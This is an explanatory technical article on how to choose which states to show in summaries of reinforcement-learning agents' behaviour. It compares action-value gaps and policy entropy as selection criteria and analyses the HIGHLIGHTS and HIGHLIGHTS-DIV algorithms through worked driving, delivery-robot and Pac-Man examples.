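# Action-value gaps and policy entropy as criteria for choosing which states to show in a summary of an agent's behaviour

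## What is a summary of an agent's behaviour, and why select states by importance?

A summary of an agent's behaviour is a small, fixed number of short clips that show a person how a trained computer program acts. The program, which researchers call an agent, might steer a rescue robot or play a video game. It has usually learned its task through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. After training, people have to decide whether to use the agent and how much to leave to it, but they don't have time to watch it in every possible situation. A summary therefore needs a rule for choosing the clips. Two such rules use numbers that the agent computes. One selects the moments when the agent's best and worst actions differ most in expected future reward, and the other selects the moments when its choice of action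 is least random.

### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) breaks down into states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. A driver going home from work and approaching the correct motorway exit can illustrate all four.

The state s is the driver's situation at one moment, made up of position, lane, speed and the cars nearby. The action a is one of the options in that state, such as taking the exit or driving on. The action leads to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), since the driver cannot be sure what the traffic will do. It also brings a numerical reward R(s, a). Here the reward is −1 for each minute on the road, so the driver collects the most reward by getting home as early as possible.

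Rewards that come later usually count for less. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less, and the agent's aim is to make the discounted total, called the return, as large as it can:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9 per minute, a minute's delay ten minutes from now counts about a third as much as one now, since 0.9¹⁰ is roughly 0.35. With γ = 1 they count equally, which keeps the driver's arithmetic simple.

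A policy, π, is an agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives π(a | s), the probability of each action a in each state s. If a driver approaching an exit takes it nine times in ten and otherwise drives on, then π(exit | s) = 0.9 and π(drive on | s) = 0.1 in that state.

The action value, or Q-value, is the return to expect from taking a particular action now and following the policy from then on:

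Q(s, a) = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), where s₀ = s, a₀ = a and π chooses every later action

If a driver gets home in 10 minutes by taking the exit and in 25 minutes on average after missing it, then Q(s, exit) = −10 and Q(s, drive on) = −25. The second value depends on what the driver does after missing the exit, so it would be lower for someone who tended to miss the next exit too.

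The state value is the return to expect from a state when the policy makes every choice, including the first. It is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

For the absent-minded driver, the state value is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−25) = −11.5. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest value, π(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a). A greedy driver never misses the exit, so the state value is the highest action value, −10.

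Policy entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions in a state:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

Policy entropy is zero for a driver who always takes the exit, about 0.33 for one who takes it nine times in ten, and 0.69, the maximum for two actions, for one who decides by tossing a coin. A greedy policy that always picks a single action in each state has zero entropy everywhere, so entropy can rank states only for agents that act with some randomness.

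An agent has to learn its action values from experience. Saulières gives the update rule of Q-learning, a standard method, which starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects one of them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate of the action's value, which is the reward just received plus the best value available from the new state, and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. In the driver's case, say the old estimate for the exit was −12. If the best available value after one minute on the slip road is −9, the new estimate is −10, and with α = 0.5 the stored value moves to −11. An agent's action values are therefore estimates, and their errors carry over into any rule that uses them to select states.

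### Choosing a few clips from many hours

Pac-Man, an arcade game in which players eat pellets in a maze while four ghosts chase them, has far more states than a table of values could hold, let alone more than a person could review. The maze in *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) has 1,293 locations. A full state includes the player's location, each ghost's location and last direction of movement, whether the player can currently eat each ghost, and which pellets remain.

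Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, turned the viewer's difficulty into a formal problem. Given recorded runs of the agent, choose a set of k clips, T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩, where each clip consists of l consecutive states together with the action that the agent took in each:

t = ⟨(sᵢ, aᵢ), (sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁), …, (sᵢ₊ₗ₋₁, aᵢ₊ₗ₋₁)⟩

A summary uses clips because a single state means little without the states around it. Seeing a self-driving car for one second, for example, tells a viewer hardly anything. The number of clips, k, is limited by the time and effort a viewer can spare. In the HIGHLIGHTS Pac-Man experiment, k was 5 and l, the number of states per clip, was 40. The HIGHLIGHTS clips came from 50 simulated games. Torrey and Taylor cut their games off at 2,000 steps. If all 50 games had run that long, a viewer would have seen 200 of 100,000 states.

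Amir and Amir used a baseline called First, which fills the five places by playing the recording from the start until the viewer runs out of time, so it omits anything that happens only later. Their other baseline, Random, samples clips uniformly from the whole recording. This removes the bias towards openings, but each kind of situation then appears about as often as it occurs, and in many tasks most situations are routine. During an hour in a traffic jam, for example, very little depends on what the car does. If one clip in twenty contains a moment when a mistake would have serious consequences, five random clips miss every such moment with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

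Something similar happened in the Pac-Man clips. The best of the three agents that Amir and Amir trained could escape ghosts and eat the power pellets that make ghosts edible for a while. The First summaries did not show this skill, and only some of the Random ones did.

Sports scouts have a similar problem with players, and they use highlight videos. Amir and Amir adopted the idea but noted that scouting videos tend to show only successes, whereas a summary of an agent should include moments of interest whether or not they go well.

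People can disagree about what makes a moment interesting. Amir and Amir chose importance, meaning how much the outcome depends on the action taken, based on the viewer's purpose. Someone deciding whether to let an agent drive learns little from watching it cruise along an empty motorway, where a good driver and a mediocre one look much the same. They learn more from watching it when another car cuts in.

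*Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) sets out several alternatives. A summary could cover the widest possible range of states, or favour those the agent is most likely to meet. For a person choosing between two agents, it could show the states in which the agents would act differently. It could also consist of the examples from which a learning algorithm would best reconstruct the policy, on the hypothesis that people would find the same examples instructive. The paper also mentions dropping the fixed k and looking for the smallest summary that guarantees, for example, a certain coverage.

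These aims can conflict. In their example of a search-and-rescue robot, a summary based on importance alone might show one near-collapse after another and never show how the robot navigates in poor visibility or reacts to a fire. A series of rare crises can also mislead viewers about what the agent normally does. Amir and Amir acknowledge this risk and suggest that a summary should convey how likely each situation is, so that people do not give single events too much or too little weight.

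Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and classified summaries as one of four ways to explain a whole policy. The largest group of papers makes the policy itself readable, either by learning it in a form such as a set of rules or a decision tree (54 works) or by fitting a readable model that imitates an opaque policy (34 works). Other researchers restate the task's states, actions and rewards in terms that a person understands, or build visual tools for inspecting the policy. A summary shows what the agent does, but doesn't give reasons or make the policy less opaque. Amir and colleagues distinguish summaries from explanations of single decisions, using the example of an agent that recommends medical treatment. An explanation of one decision would give the reasons for prescribing a drug to one patient, while a summary would show a series of patients and the treatment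 that the agent assigns to each.

### From teaching budgets to summaries

HIGHLIGHTS scores a state's importance as its highest action value minus its lowest. This score comes from research in which a teacher agent can suggest the next action to a student agent that is still learning a task.

Torrey and Taylor trace the measure to Clouse's 1996 doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*. They report that Clouse used it to approximate the learner's confidence in a state rather than the state's importance. The learner asked for advice when the difference between its action values was small, because near-equal values suggested that it was unsure which action to take.

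Torrey and Taylor (2012), in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, moved the decision about when to give advice from the student to the teacher. They did not yet use the spread of action values. Instead, they counted how often each agent had updated its values in a state, and made advice more likely where the teacher had more such experience than the student. In a 20-by-20 maze, this worked about as well as giving advice with the same probability everywhere, but used roughly a hundredth of the advice. They attributed the lack of further gain to the maze having no "critical decision points" at which the timing of advice would matter. Their method outperformed uniform-probability advice in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a slope, and they thought this task might contain such points.

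A year later, in their paper on teaching budgets, Torrey and Taylor directly measured how much depends on the choice of action in a state. Their teacher could give advice only n times, mainly because they eventually had human students in mind, whose patience would be limited. They observed that a single move can decide the outcome at some moments in a game but makes little difference at others. Under their "importance advising" rule, the teacher gives advice only in states where the difference between its own highest and lowest action values reaches a threshold t.

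This is the same quantity Clouse used, but advice is now given when the difference is large instead of small. Both uses are reasonable because one applies to a student's estimates and the other to a teacher's. When a half-trained student gives actions nearly equal values, the choice between them may be unimportant, or the student may not have learned yet that it matters. The first explanation is much more likely for a well-trained teacher.

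In Pac-Man the teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. When teacher and student had the same design, saving the advice for important states was slightly but consistently better than giving it all at the start. The advantage was less reliable when their designs differed, and two of six pairings showed no statistically significant difference between the strategies. Advising only when the state was important and the student had announced a wrong move worked better. These results are real but modest evidence that the score identifies good moments to use limited advice. Part of the benefit came from knowing where the student was about to go wrong, which the score does not measure.

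In 2016, Amir, Kamar and colleagues objected in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* that a teacher of this kind has to monitor the student constantly until the budget runs out, which is unrealistic for a person. They had the student ask for attention first, and the teacher then decided whether advice was worthwhile. This reduced the attention the teacher had to give, with similar gains in learning.

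Ofra Amir, who led that work, also co-wrote the HIGHLIGHTS paper two years later, in 2018. HIGHLIGHTS uses the score to choose clips of a trained agent for a person to watch. The viewer's time is limited, so a budget of k clips replaces the budget of n pieces of advice. This use assumes that the states that matter most to an agent's reward are also the ones that people find most revealing, which need not be true. Torrey and Taylor judged the score by how fast a program learned, but a summary succeeds only if it helps a person understand the agent better. Also in 2018, Huang and colleagues proposed showing people a robot's critical states to help them decide when to trust it, with low policy entropy as one way of finding those states.

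## What does the gap between action values measure, and why does it favour high-stakes states?

An action-value gap measures how much expected reward an agent gives up if it takes one action instead of another and then returns to its usual policy. HIGHLIGHTS compares the best action with the worst. A summary method could instead compare the best action with the second best, or with the average of all actions, and the choice affects which states a viewer sees.

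### Three gaps in four states

For a state s with n actions, the three gaps are:

Best-worst gap = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Best-second gap = maxₐ Q(s, a) − the second-highest Q(s, a)

Best-mean gap = maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/n) Σₐ Q(s, a)

Reinforcement-learning researchers often call the best-second gap "the action gap". It is zero whenever two actions tie for the highest value.

A hypothetical delivery robot with four actions shows how much the three can differ. The table lists the action values in each state from highest to lowest, so the first number may not belong to the same action in every row.

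| State | Action values | Best-worst gap | Best-second gap | Best-mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 10, 9.8, 9.8, 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.225 |
| Stair edge | 10, 10, 9, −90 | 100 | 0 | 25.25 |
| Narrow door | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Already falling | −90, −90, −90, −90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the open floor, it hardly matters what the robot does. At the stair edge, three actions are safe and one sends it down the stairs, and once it is falling, no action helps. At the narrow door, one action gets it through and the other three leave it stuck outside.

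The best-worst gap ranks the stair edge far above the other states because one action there is disastrous. The best-second gap ranks the stair edge below the open floor and tied with falling, because the robot has two equally good ways to stay safe. It ranks the narrow door highest because that is the only state where the robot's second choice is much worse than its first.

The best-mean gap gives the same order here as the best-worst gap, but the stair edge now scores about 3.4 times as much as the door instead of ten times. The two gaps can also rank states differently. Suppose the robot comes to a kerb where the values are 10, 10, 10 and −10. The kerb's best-worst gap is 20, twice the door's, but its best-mean gap is only 5, against 7.5 for the door. The order changes because the mean depends on how many actions are bad as well as how bad they are.

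With n actions, the best-mean gap is between 1/n and (n − 1)/n of the best-worst gap. This fraction is smallest when one action is bad and the rest are equally good, and largest when one is good and the rest are equally bad. With four actions, it ranges from a quarter to three quarters, and the stair edge and the door are close to the two ends. With a hundred, it ranges from 1% to 99%, so the choice of gap matters much more.

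Amir and Amir acknowledge that their score is sensitive to the number of actions, and that it may make little sense when there are many, because the agent would never consider the worst one. For example, if a car can choose among a hundred steering angles, one of them would lead into the crash barrier at almost every point on a motorway. The gap between the best and worst actions would then be large nearly everywhere, and a summary could be as likely to show ordinary driving as an emergency.

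They suggest the variance of the action values as one alternative, but variance doesn't distinguish one good action among bad ones from one bad action among good ones. The values 10, 0, 0, 0 and the values 10, 10, 10, 0 both have a variance of 18.75, while their best-mean gaps are 7.5 and 2.5. Researchers who summarised agents playing Atari video games later measured the gap between the best action and the second best, instead of the worst, for reasons related to errors in the agents' value estimates.

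### The cost of one wrong action

The link between gaps and stakes follows from the definition of an action value. Take a greedy agent whose values are correct. In state s it expects to collect V(s), which equals its highest action value. Now suppose that it takes some other action a, just once, and follows its policy from then on. The return to expect is Q(s, a) by definition, so the price of the deviation is:

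cost(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a)

The cost is zero for the best action and can't be negative for any other. Each gap is then the cost of a particular kind of mistake:

- The best-worst gap is the cost of the worst possible action.
- The best-mean gap is the expected cost of one action picked uniformly at random. At the stair edge, a random action costs 0, 0, 1 or 100 with equal probability, which averages 25.25.
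- The best-second gap is the least that the agent can lose by taking anything other than its first choice.

In a state with a large best-worst gap, a single action could therefore lose a lot of reward. Amir and Amir compare missing a motorway exit, which can cause a long delay, with missing a turn in a city, which matters little if the next turn leads to a similar arrival time. For the driver in the earlier example, the gap at the exit is 25 − 10 = 15 minutes. If missing a city turn adds one minute to the journey, the gap there is 1 minute.

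The best-worst gap measures what is at stake for a particular agent, so it also depends on how well that agent recovers from a mistake. A driver who would usually miss the next exit as well might need 40 minutes after a mistake here, and the gap at the same exit would be 30 instead of 15. Two agents can therefore have different high-gap states on the same road, even if both know their own action values exactly.

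If an agent acts with some randomness, V(s) is lower than the highest action value, so the gap no longer equals the loss relative to the agent's average return. The absent-minded driver's state value is −11.5, and driving on takes 13.5 minutes longer than that average but 15 minutes longer than taking the exit.

None of the three gaps includes the probability that the agent will make the mistake. The absent-minded driver misses the exit one time in ten and is delayed 15 minutes, which is an average loss of 1.5 minutes. A driver with the same two action values who missed it once in a million trips would have the same best-worst gap but lose almost nothing on average. A viewer who sees a high-gap clip learns that the decision mattered, but has to judge from the behaviour on screen whether the agent can be relied on to decide well.

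### From one mistake to many

An agent may make several mistakes in one run, and the costs of single mistakes turn out to add up exactly. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved this as a step towards a training method that improves a policy gradually. Their result, now known as the performance difference lemma, uses the advantage of an action:

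A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

For a greedy agent, the advantage is the cost of the action with a minus sign. The lemma compares any two policies, an old one and a new one, that start from the same state s₀. With returns in the form used so far, it reads:

return of new policy − return of old policy = expected value of (A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …)

The new policy chooses all the actions and so determines which states the agent visits. The advantages on the right-hand side use the old policy's values. Kakade and Langford multiply every value by 1 − γ and write the sum as an average over states, which is equivalent.

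*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof. On average, the advantage of the action at step t equals rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), which is the reward received plus the change in how good the situation is. In the discounted sum of these terms, the γV(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γV(s₁) from the second, the γ²V(s₂) from the second cancels the −γ²V(s₂) from the third, and so on. This leaves the new policy's total discounted reward minus V(s₀), which is what the old policy would have earned.

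The driver's journey can serve as a check, with γ = 1. A careless driver misses the exit, which adds 15 minutes. Five minutes later, the driver reaches a second exit, from which the journey home should take 20 minutes. The driver misses that one too and takes 32 minutes from there, so the second mistake adds 12 minutes. The whole trip takes 5 + 32 = 37 minutes instead of 10, a difference of 27 minutes, which equals 15 + 12.

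This justifies the best-worst gap more strongly than the loss from a single mistake does. If the old policy is greedy, no action can lose more reward than the best-worst gap in the state where the agent takes it. Any other policy therefore loses at most the discounted sum of the best-worst gaps along its path. Mistakes in states with a gap of zero add nothing to this loss, however many there are.

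The lemma also raises a problem for summaries, because it adds up losses over the states that the new policy visits, which the old policy may rarely reach. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. They were concerned that a policy can look nearly optimal on the states it visits now, while large improvements remain available in states that a better policy would visit.

In a summary the mismatch is reversed, because the clips come from recordings of the trained agent. The careless driver's 12-minute mistake happens at an exit that the good driver never reaches, so a recording of the good driver can't contain it. If the delivery robot always keeps well away from stairs, its recordings contain no stair-edge states to rank. Its summary would consist of decisions with less at stake, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the robot never has to deal with anything dangerous.

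### The same weight in imitation learning

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) arrived at almost the same score as HIGHLIGHTS while working on a different problem. They wanted to check formally that a controller is safe, which is very hard when the controller is a neural network. Their algorithm, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate the network, because a tree is a series of simple tests that verification software can handle.

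A small decision tree can't copy every choice the network makes, so the training method has to determine which errors matter. Bastani and colleagues started from DAgger, an imitation method that treats all disagreements with the network alike. They instead measure an error by V(s) − Q(s, a), where a is the tree's action and the values are the network's. Their version of the performance difference lemma shows that these losses, summed over the steps of a task, equal the total reward lost by following the tree instead of the network.

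In a task constructed to show how misleading a count of disagreements can be, the network earns a reward equal to the number of steps, say 30. One imitator very rarely disagrees with the network but earns nothing. Another disagrees on a large share of the steps but earns more than 29. Counting disagreements ranks the first imitator higher, while adding up the reward lost through each disagreement ranks the second higher.

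Under DAgger's guarantee, the reward an imitator loses can grow with the square of the task's length. In the theory behind VIPER, the loss grows only in proportion to the length, as long as the imitator is accurate in critical states. The difference comes from these states, which is what Bastani and colleagues call states where any action but the right one loses all later reward. In cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, a critical state would be one where a single wrong push makes the pole fall.

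To put this into practice, VIPER draws its training states with a probability proportional to:

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

*MAVIPER* (2022), which extends VIPER to tasks with several agents, gives the same formula when it describes VIPER. For a greedy network, the weight equals the gap between the best and worst action values. With the delivery robot's values, a stair-edge state would receive 200 times the weight of an open-floor state.

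The formula treats every error in a state as if it were the worst one. At the stair edge, a tree that chose the other equally good action would lose no reward, but the training process would penalise it as heavily as one that walked the robot down the stairs. This is acceptable in training, because the weight can overestimate the reward lost through an error but never underestimate it. In a summary, however, a high score doesn't distinguish a state with only one safe action from a state with several.

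Some networks output action probabilities but no action values. For these networks, Bastani and colleagues used the logarithm of each action's probability in place of its value, which makes the gap close to a measure of how certain the policy is about which action to take.

VIPER produced trees of fewer than 1,000 nodes that played perfectly in cart-pole and in a version of the video game Pong where the input was a list of positions instead of an image. The trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. This is good evidence that the best-worst gap picks out states where the right action matters for performance. But as in Torrey and Taylor's advice experiments, the learner was a program, not a person.

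### What the gap leaves out even when the values are correct

The falling robot has a gap of zero because no action can save it. A safely parked robot can also have a gap of zero. Adding the same number to every action value in a state leaves all three gaps unchanged, so a gap doesn't measure how good or bad the state is. The state value does, and it is −90 for the falling robot. Someone who wanted to see failures would need to rank states by state value as well.

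A fall might still appear in a summary if it directly follows a mistake at the stair edge, since each clip includes the states around the selected one. Gradual failures are harder to detect this way. A robot that took the worst action on the open floor 200 times would lose only 0.5 each time, so no state would have a gap above 0.5. Without discounting, though, the losses would add up to 100, the same as the loss from the fall. The performance difference lemma includes losses of every size, while a rule that selects only the few largest gaps leaves out the small ones.

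A large gap also doesn't mean that a different action would visibly change what happens next. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) encountered this problem in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* when they built COViz, a method that shows what an agent did alongside what would have happened if it had acted differently. Their agents drove a car on a simulated motorway and could speed up, slow down, change lane to either side or do nothing. To generate the alternative path at each state, COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action, then lets it follow its normal policy for seven more steps.

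Amitai and colleagues tried choosing states by the difference in value between the preferred action and either the second-best or the least preferred one. This didn't suit their purpose, because in states with large differences the agent had such a strong incentive to return to its original path that the alternative path looked almost identical to it. They note that the effect depends on the domain, because in some tasks an agent can't return after deviating.

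At first sight this seems to contradict the link between gaps and stakes. If the agent can undo a mistake at no cost, correct action values should be equal. But an agent can also undo a mistake and still have lost reward in the meantime. Splitting the gap after k steps makes this clear. For the best action a* and an alternative a:

Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) = (difference in expected discounted reward over the first k steps) + γᵏ × (difference in expected state value after k steps)

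Suppose a car earns 8 for every step in the right-hand lane, and one wrong action takes it out of the lane for two steps. With γ = 1, the gap is 16, all of it in the first part of the formula, and the car then continues as before. Now suppose a different wrong action loses no reward at first but leaves the car behind a slow lorry, in a state whose value is 10 lower. The gap is then only 10, all of it in the second part, although this mistake changes the rest of the drive. The COViz agents had similar rewards, for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane, in different proportions. Errors in their learned values may also explain part of the result.

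Amitai and colleagues switched to a score called last-state importance, which corresponds to the second part of the formula. They compare the state that the agent reaches after k steps on the real path, sᵖ, with the one it reaches on the alternative path, s^q:

importance = |V(sᵖ) − V(s^q)|

This score favours states where the two paths end in situations of very different value, which suits a side-by-side video. It has the opposite weakness, because a brief detour scores close to zero even when it loses a lot of reward. It also requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try a different action, whereas a gap needs only the agent's action values. Amitai and colleagues argue that the effect of forcing a single different action is often negligible or easy to reverse, and suggest forcing a sequence of them instead.

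### When a large gap marks a routine reward

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, looked at which states have large best-worst gaps in mini-Pacman, a version of Pac-Man with one ghost and one pill that makes the ghost edible. They trained one policy to eat all the food, with no reward for eating the ghost, and another to hunt the ghost, with no reward for food. They estimated the action values and picked out the high-gap states in two scenarios for each policy.

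The states selected for the ghost-hunting policy had Pac-Man fairly close to the ghost. In one of them, moving left could end with the ghost eating Pac-Man, while moving up or down would let the game continue, so the stakes were high in the ordinary sense. The states selected for the food-eating policy had Pac-Man directly next to food. Luss and colleagues attribute the large gaps there to the difference between eating the pill, which this policy's rewards penalised, and moving away from it.

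Discounting alone can also produce a gap for ordinary food, even if the food won't disappear. Suppose a pellet is worth 10 points and γ = 0.9. If Pac-Man eats it now, the return is 10. If Pac-Man steps away and comes back, it eats the pellet two steps later, for a return of 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. The gap is 1.9. If Pac-Man were five steps from the pellet, the same two-step detour would reduce the return by about 1.1. The gap therefore grows as the agent approaches a reward and peaks just before the agent collects it, although the worse action only delays the reward briefly.

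Other rewards can disappear if the agent delays. In the HIGHLIGHTS version of the game, an ordinary pellet is worth 10 points, a power pellet 50 and an edible ghost 200, but ghosts are edible only for a limited time. Hesitating next to one could lose the agent all 200 points. Amir and Amir count such opportunities as important states, along with moments when a ghost is about to catch Pac-Man, so a viewer who expects every clip to show a near-disaster will misread some of them.

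Luss and colleagues raised the comparison because they wanted a summary to show strategic states, which are intermediate goals that the policy is heading for, such as the doorway out of a room. A square next to some food is a poor guide to where Pac-Man is going. They accept that clips selected by the gap can give people an idea of what a policy does, but they object that the selected states aren't ones to aim for. The four scenarios illustrate this difference in purpose, but they can't establish how often high-gap states would make poor goals in other games.

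### Ranking whole runs by their average gap

In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) used the gap to rank complete runs instead of single states. They averaged the best-worst gap over all the steps of a run, then tested whether multiplying each step's gap by a second factor improved the ranking.

They tested this in two standard simulations. In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land safely, and each run lasts at most 1,000 steps. In Acrobot, a jointed arm has to swing its free end up to a target height in as few steps as possible. The runs came from throughout the agents' training, so they included both good and bad ones. The table gives the averages for the five runs that each score ranked highest.

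| Second factor | LunarLander reward | LunarLander steps | Acrobot reward | Acrobot steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (gap only) | 116.87 | 1,000 | −69.0 | 70.0 |
| Error in the value estimate | 117.37 | 1,000 | −69.8 | 70.8 |
| State value, scaled by its range | 120.59 | 1,000 | −69.0 | 70.0 |
| Low policy entropy | 121.27 | 871 | −72.2 | 73.2 |
| Chosen action's value relative to the average | 188.12 | 433.2 | −69.0 | 70.0 |
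| State value relative to the goal state | 207.13 | 319.2 | −67.8 | 68.8 |

In LunarLander, the gap alone selected runs that used all the available time. Multiplying the gap by the state's value relative to the goal's selected much shorter runs with far higher rewards. In Acrobot, the same change shortened the runs by just over one step in 70.

One possible reason for the LunarLander result is that a single bad manoeuvre can crash a craft at any point while it hovers near the ground. Its gap could stay high for 1,000 steps, while a quick landing would contain fewer such moments. The figures reported by Clifford F and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that closeness to the goal is essential for picking out successful runs. State value scaled by its range also measures closeness to the goal, but it barely improved on the gap alone. Most of the improvement came from comparing the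 chosen action with the average, which doesn't measure closeness to the goal.

For the second test, Clifford F and colleagues took a top-ranked run and, at each step, replaced the agent's action with a different one and let the policy continue from there. All the alternatives were worse when the value-based score had selected the run, but some were better when the gap alone had selected it. They took these better alternatives as a failure of the gap.

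The best-worst gap doesn't depend on which action the agent took. A robot that steps back from the stair edge and a robot that walks over it have the same gap of 100 in that state if their action values are the same. This is a failure only if the aim is to find runs in which the agent did everything right. Someone judging whether to rely on the robot needs to see both kinds of behaviour.

For that viewer, the value-based factor could even make the selection worse. Suppose two states both have a gap of 100, but the robot can still expect a return of 10 in one and only 1 in the other, where it is already in trouble. If both are measured against the same goal, the second state would get a tenth of the first one's score. A score that increases with closeness to success tends to rank such states lower, although they may reveal the most about how the robot copes.

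Clifford F and colleagues report that ranking runs becomes less informative once an agent is fully trained, because most of its runs are nearly identical in quality. For such agents, they propose looking for the few critical states within a single run.

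## How does HIGHLIGHTS build a summary, and how is variety added?

HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary while the agent is running, calculating the best-worst gap of each state the agent reaches and keeping only the clips with the largest gaps so far. These clips may all show one kind of scene, so Amir and Amir also designed HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state only with the most similar state in the summary and keeps the one with the larger gap. Other researchers have skipped states that are too similar to those already chosen, or have grouped states and shown one from each group.

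### The algorithm step by step

Amir and Amir used these settings in their Pac-Man experiments:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Clips in the summary (k) | 5 |
| States per clip (l) | 40 |
| Simulated games | 50 |
| Interval before the algorithm can select another state | 50 steps |
| States shown after the selected one | 10 |

The algorithm maintains a running list of the last 40 states and actions, and a queue of up to five clips ordered by score. At every step of every game, it does the following:

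1. The agent acts. The algorithm adds the state and the action to the running list, and drops the oldest entry if the list is full.
2. If a countdown is running, it goes down by one.
3. The algorithm calculates the state's importance score.
4. If the algorithm selected a state exactly ten steps earlier, it copies the running list into that state's clip.
5. If the countdown is at zero, the new state can enter the summary. It takes a free place if there is one. Otherwise it has to score higher than the lowest-scoring clip, which it then replaces. After selecting a state, the algorithm stores the state's score and sets the countdown to 50.

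HIGHLIGHTS copies the running list ten steps after the selected state because the clip has to show what the agent did next. By then, the list contains the 29 states before the selected one, the selected state and the ten states after it.

The first state of the first game and the states at steps 51, 101, 151 and 201 all get places whatever their scores, because the queue is not yet full. The summary therefore starts with more or less arbitrary moments and improves as higher-scoring ones replace them. Once the queue is full, the lowest score in it never falls.

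Selected states are at least 50 steps apart, so two clips from the same game have at least ten unseen steps between them. Clips could overlap if the states were less than 40 steps apart.

Amir and Amir chose to process states as they arrive because this takes less time and memory than recording everything first. With their settings, the algorithm holds at most 240 states at once, 200 in the queue and 40 in the running list. It can also run during the agent's training with no extra overhead.

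The published pseudocode doesn't clear the running list or the countdown when a game ends. If the algorithm selects a state five steps before the end of a game, the clip continues into the start of the next game. It would be better to store the clip as soon as the game ends, since a viewer would want to see the last few steps before a fatal mistake clearly.

### What the waiting period can hide

Importance often builds up over several steps, for example as a ghost closes in on Pac-Man. The algorithm selects the first state that scores high enough, and the countdown then prevents it from selecting a higher-scoring one soon after.

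Suppose the five clips in the summary have scores of 6, 20, 22, 30 and 31. A ghost approaches, and the next states score 4, 7, 11, 18 and 25. The score of 7 is higher than the lowest score in the summary, so that state's clip replaces the clip that scored 6. The algorithm then ignores the states that score 11, 18 and 25, because the countdown is running.

The clip would still show the most important moment, which comes three steps after the selected state. But the clip's stored score is 7 instead of 25, so a state with a score of 8 in a later game would replace it. If the algorithm had scored the clip by its peak, it would have ranked third of the five. When the build-up takes longer than ten steps, the clip ends before the peak, and the summary may not show it.

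The problem is worst early on, when the lowest score in the summary is still low. If that score had already been 20, the states scoring 7, 11 and 18 would not have entered the summary, and the algorithm would have selected the peak itself with the correct score. Over 50 games, a common kind of scene will probably come up again after the lowest score has risen, but a rare, dangerous scene from an early game may not.

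A simple fix would be to raise the stored score to the highest score in the ten following states when the algorithm copies the clip. This would prevent lower-scoring clips from replacing it, but would not account for peaks after those ten states.

### Competing only with the most similar clip

If being cornered by ghosts is the most dangerous thing that happens to Pac-Man, all five clips in a basic summary may show Pac-Man in a corner. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV tries to prevent this by changing the rule for replacing clips. It finds the state in the summary that is most similar to the new one and compares their scores. If the new state scores higher, its clip replaces the similar state's clip. Otherwise, the summary doesn't change, even if it contains other clips with much lower scores.

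A two-clip summary can show how the rules differ. It contains state A, with a score of 10, and state B, with a score of 3. The table shows the result if either of two new states arrives next.

| New state | Basic HIGHLIGHTS | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
|---|---|---|
| D: score 5, most like A | D replaces B, leaving A and D | Rejects D, leaving A and B |
| C: score 12, unlike both but slightly nearer A | C replaces B, leaving A and C | C replaces A, leaving B and C |

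State D is the case Amir and Amir had in mind. The basic method keeps two versions of the same scene, while DIV keeps a less important scene that shows the viewer something different.

DIV does worse with state C, which doesn't resemble either clip. The rule still compares C with the nearer clip, which is A by a small margin. The summary then loses A, which has a score of 10 and duplicates nothing, and keeps a clip with a score of 3. The basic method ends up with two clips that are both important and different.

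This happens because DIV uses similarity only to choose which clip to compare with the new state on importance. It never checks whether the two are actually alike, so it can even reduce variety. For example, suppose states lie along a line and the summary contains A at 0 and B at 10. A more important state at 4 is nearer to A and replaces it. A still more important state at 6.9 is slightly nearer to the state at 4 than to B, so it replaces the state at 4. The two clips started 10 apart and are now 3.1 apart.

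DIV also gives up most of the basic method's guarantee about importance. Ignoring ties, a basic summary always ends up with the k highest-scoring states among those the algorithm considered while the countdown was at zero. DIV guarantees only that the highest-scoring of these states is included, since it outscores any clip it is compared with and no later state can outscore it. The second-highest can be dropped, as A is when C arrives.

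In return, DIV reduces the harm from scores that are too low. In the ghost example, a clip with a peak of 25 had a stored score of 7, so under the basic rule any state with a score of 8 could replace it. Under DIV, a state can replace it only if it resembles this clip more than any other clip in the summary. That state will often be another instance of the same scene, so the scene stays in the summary.

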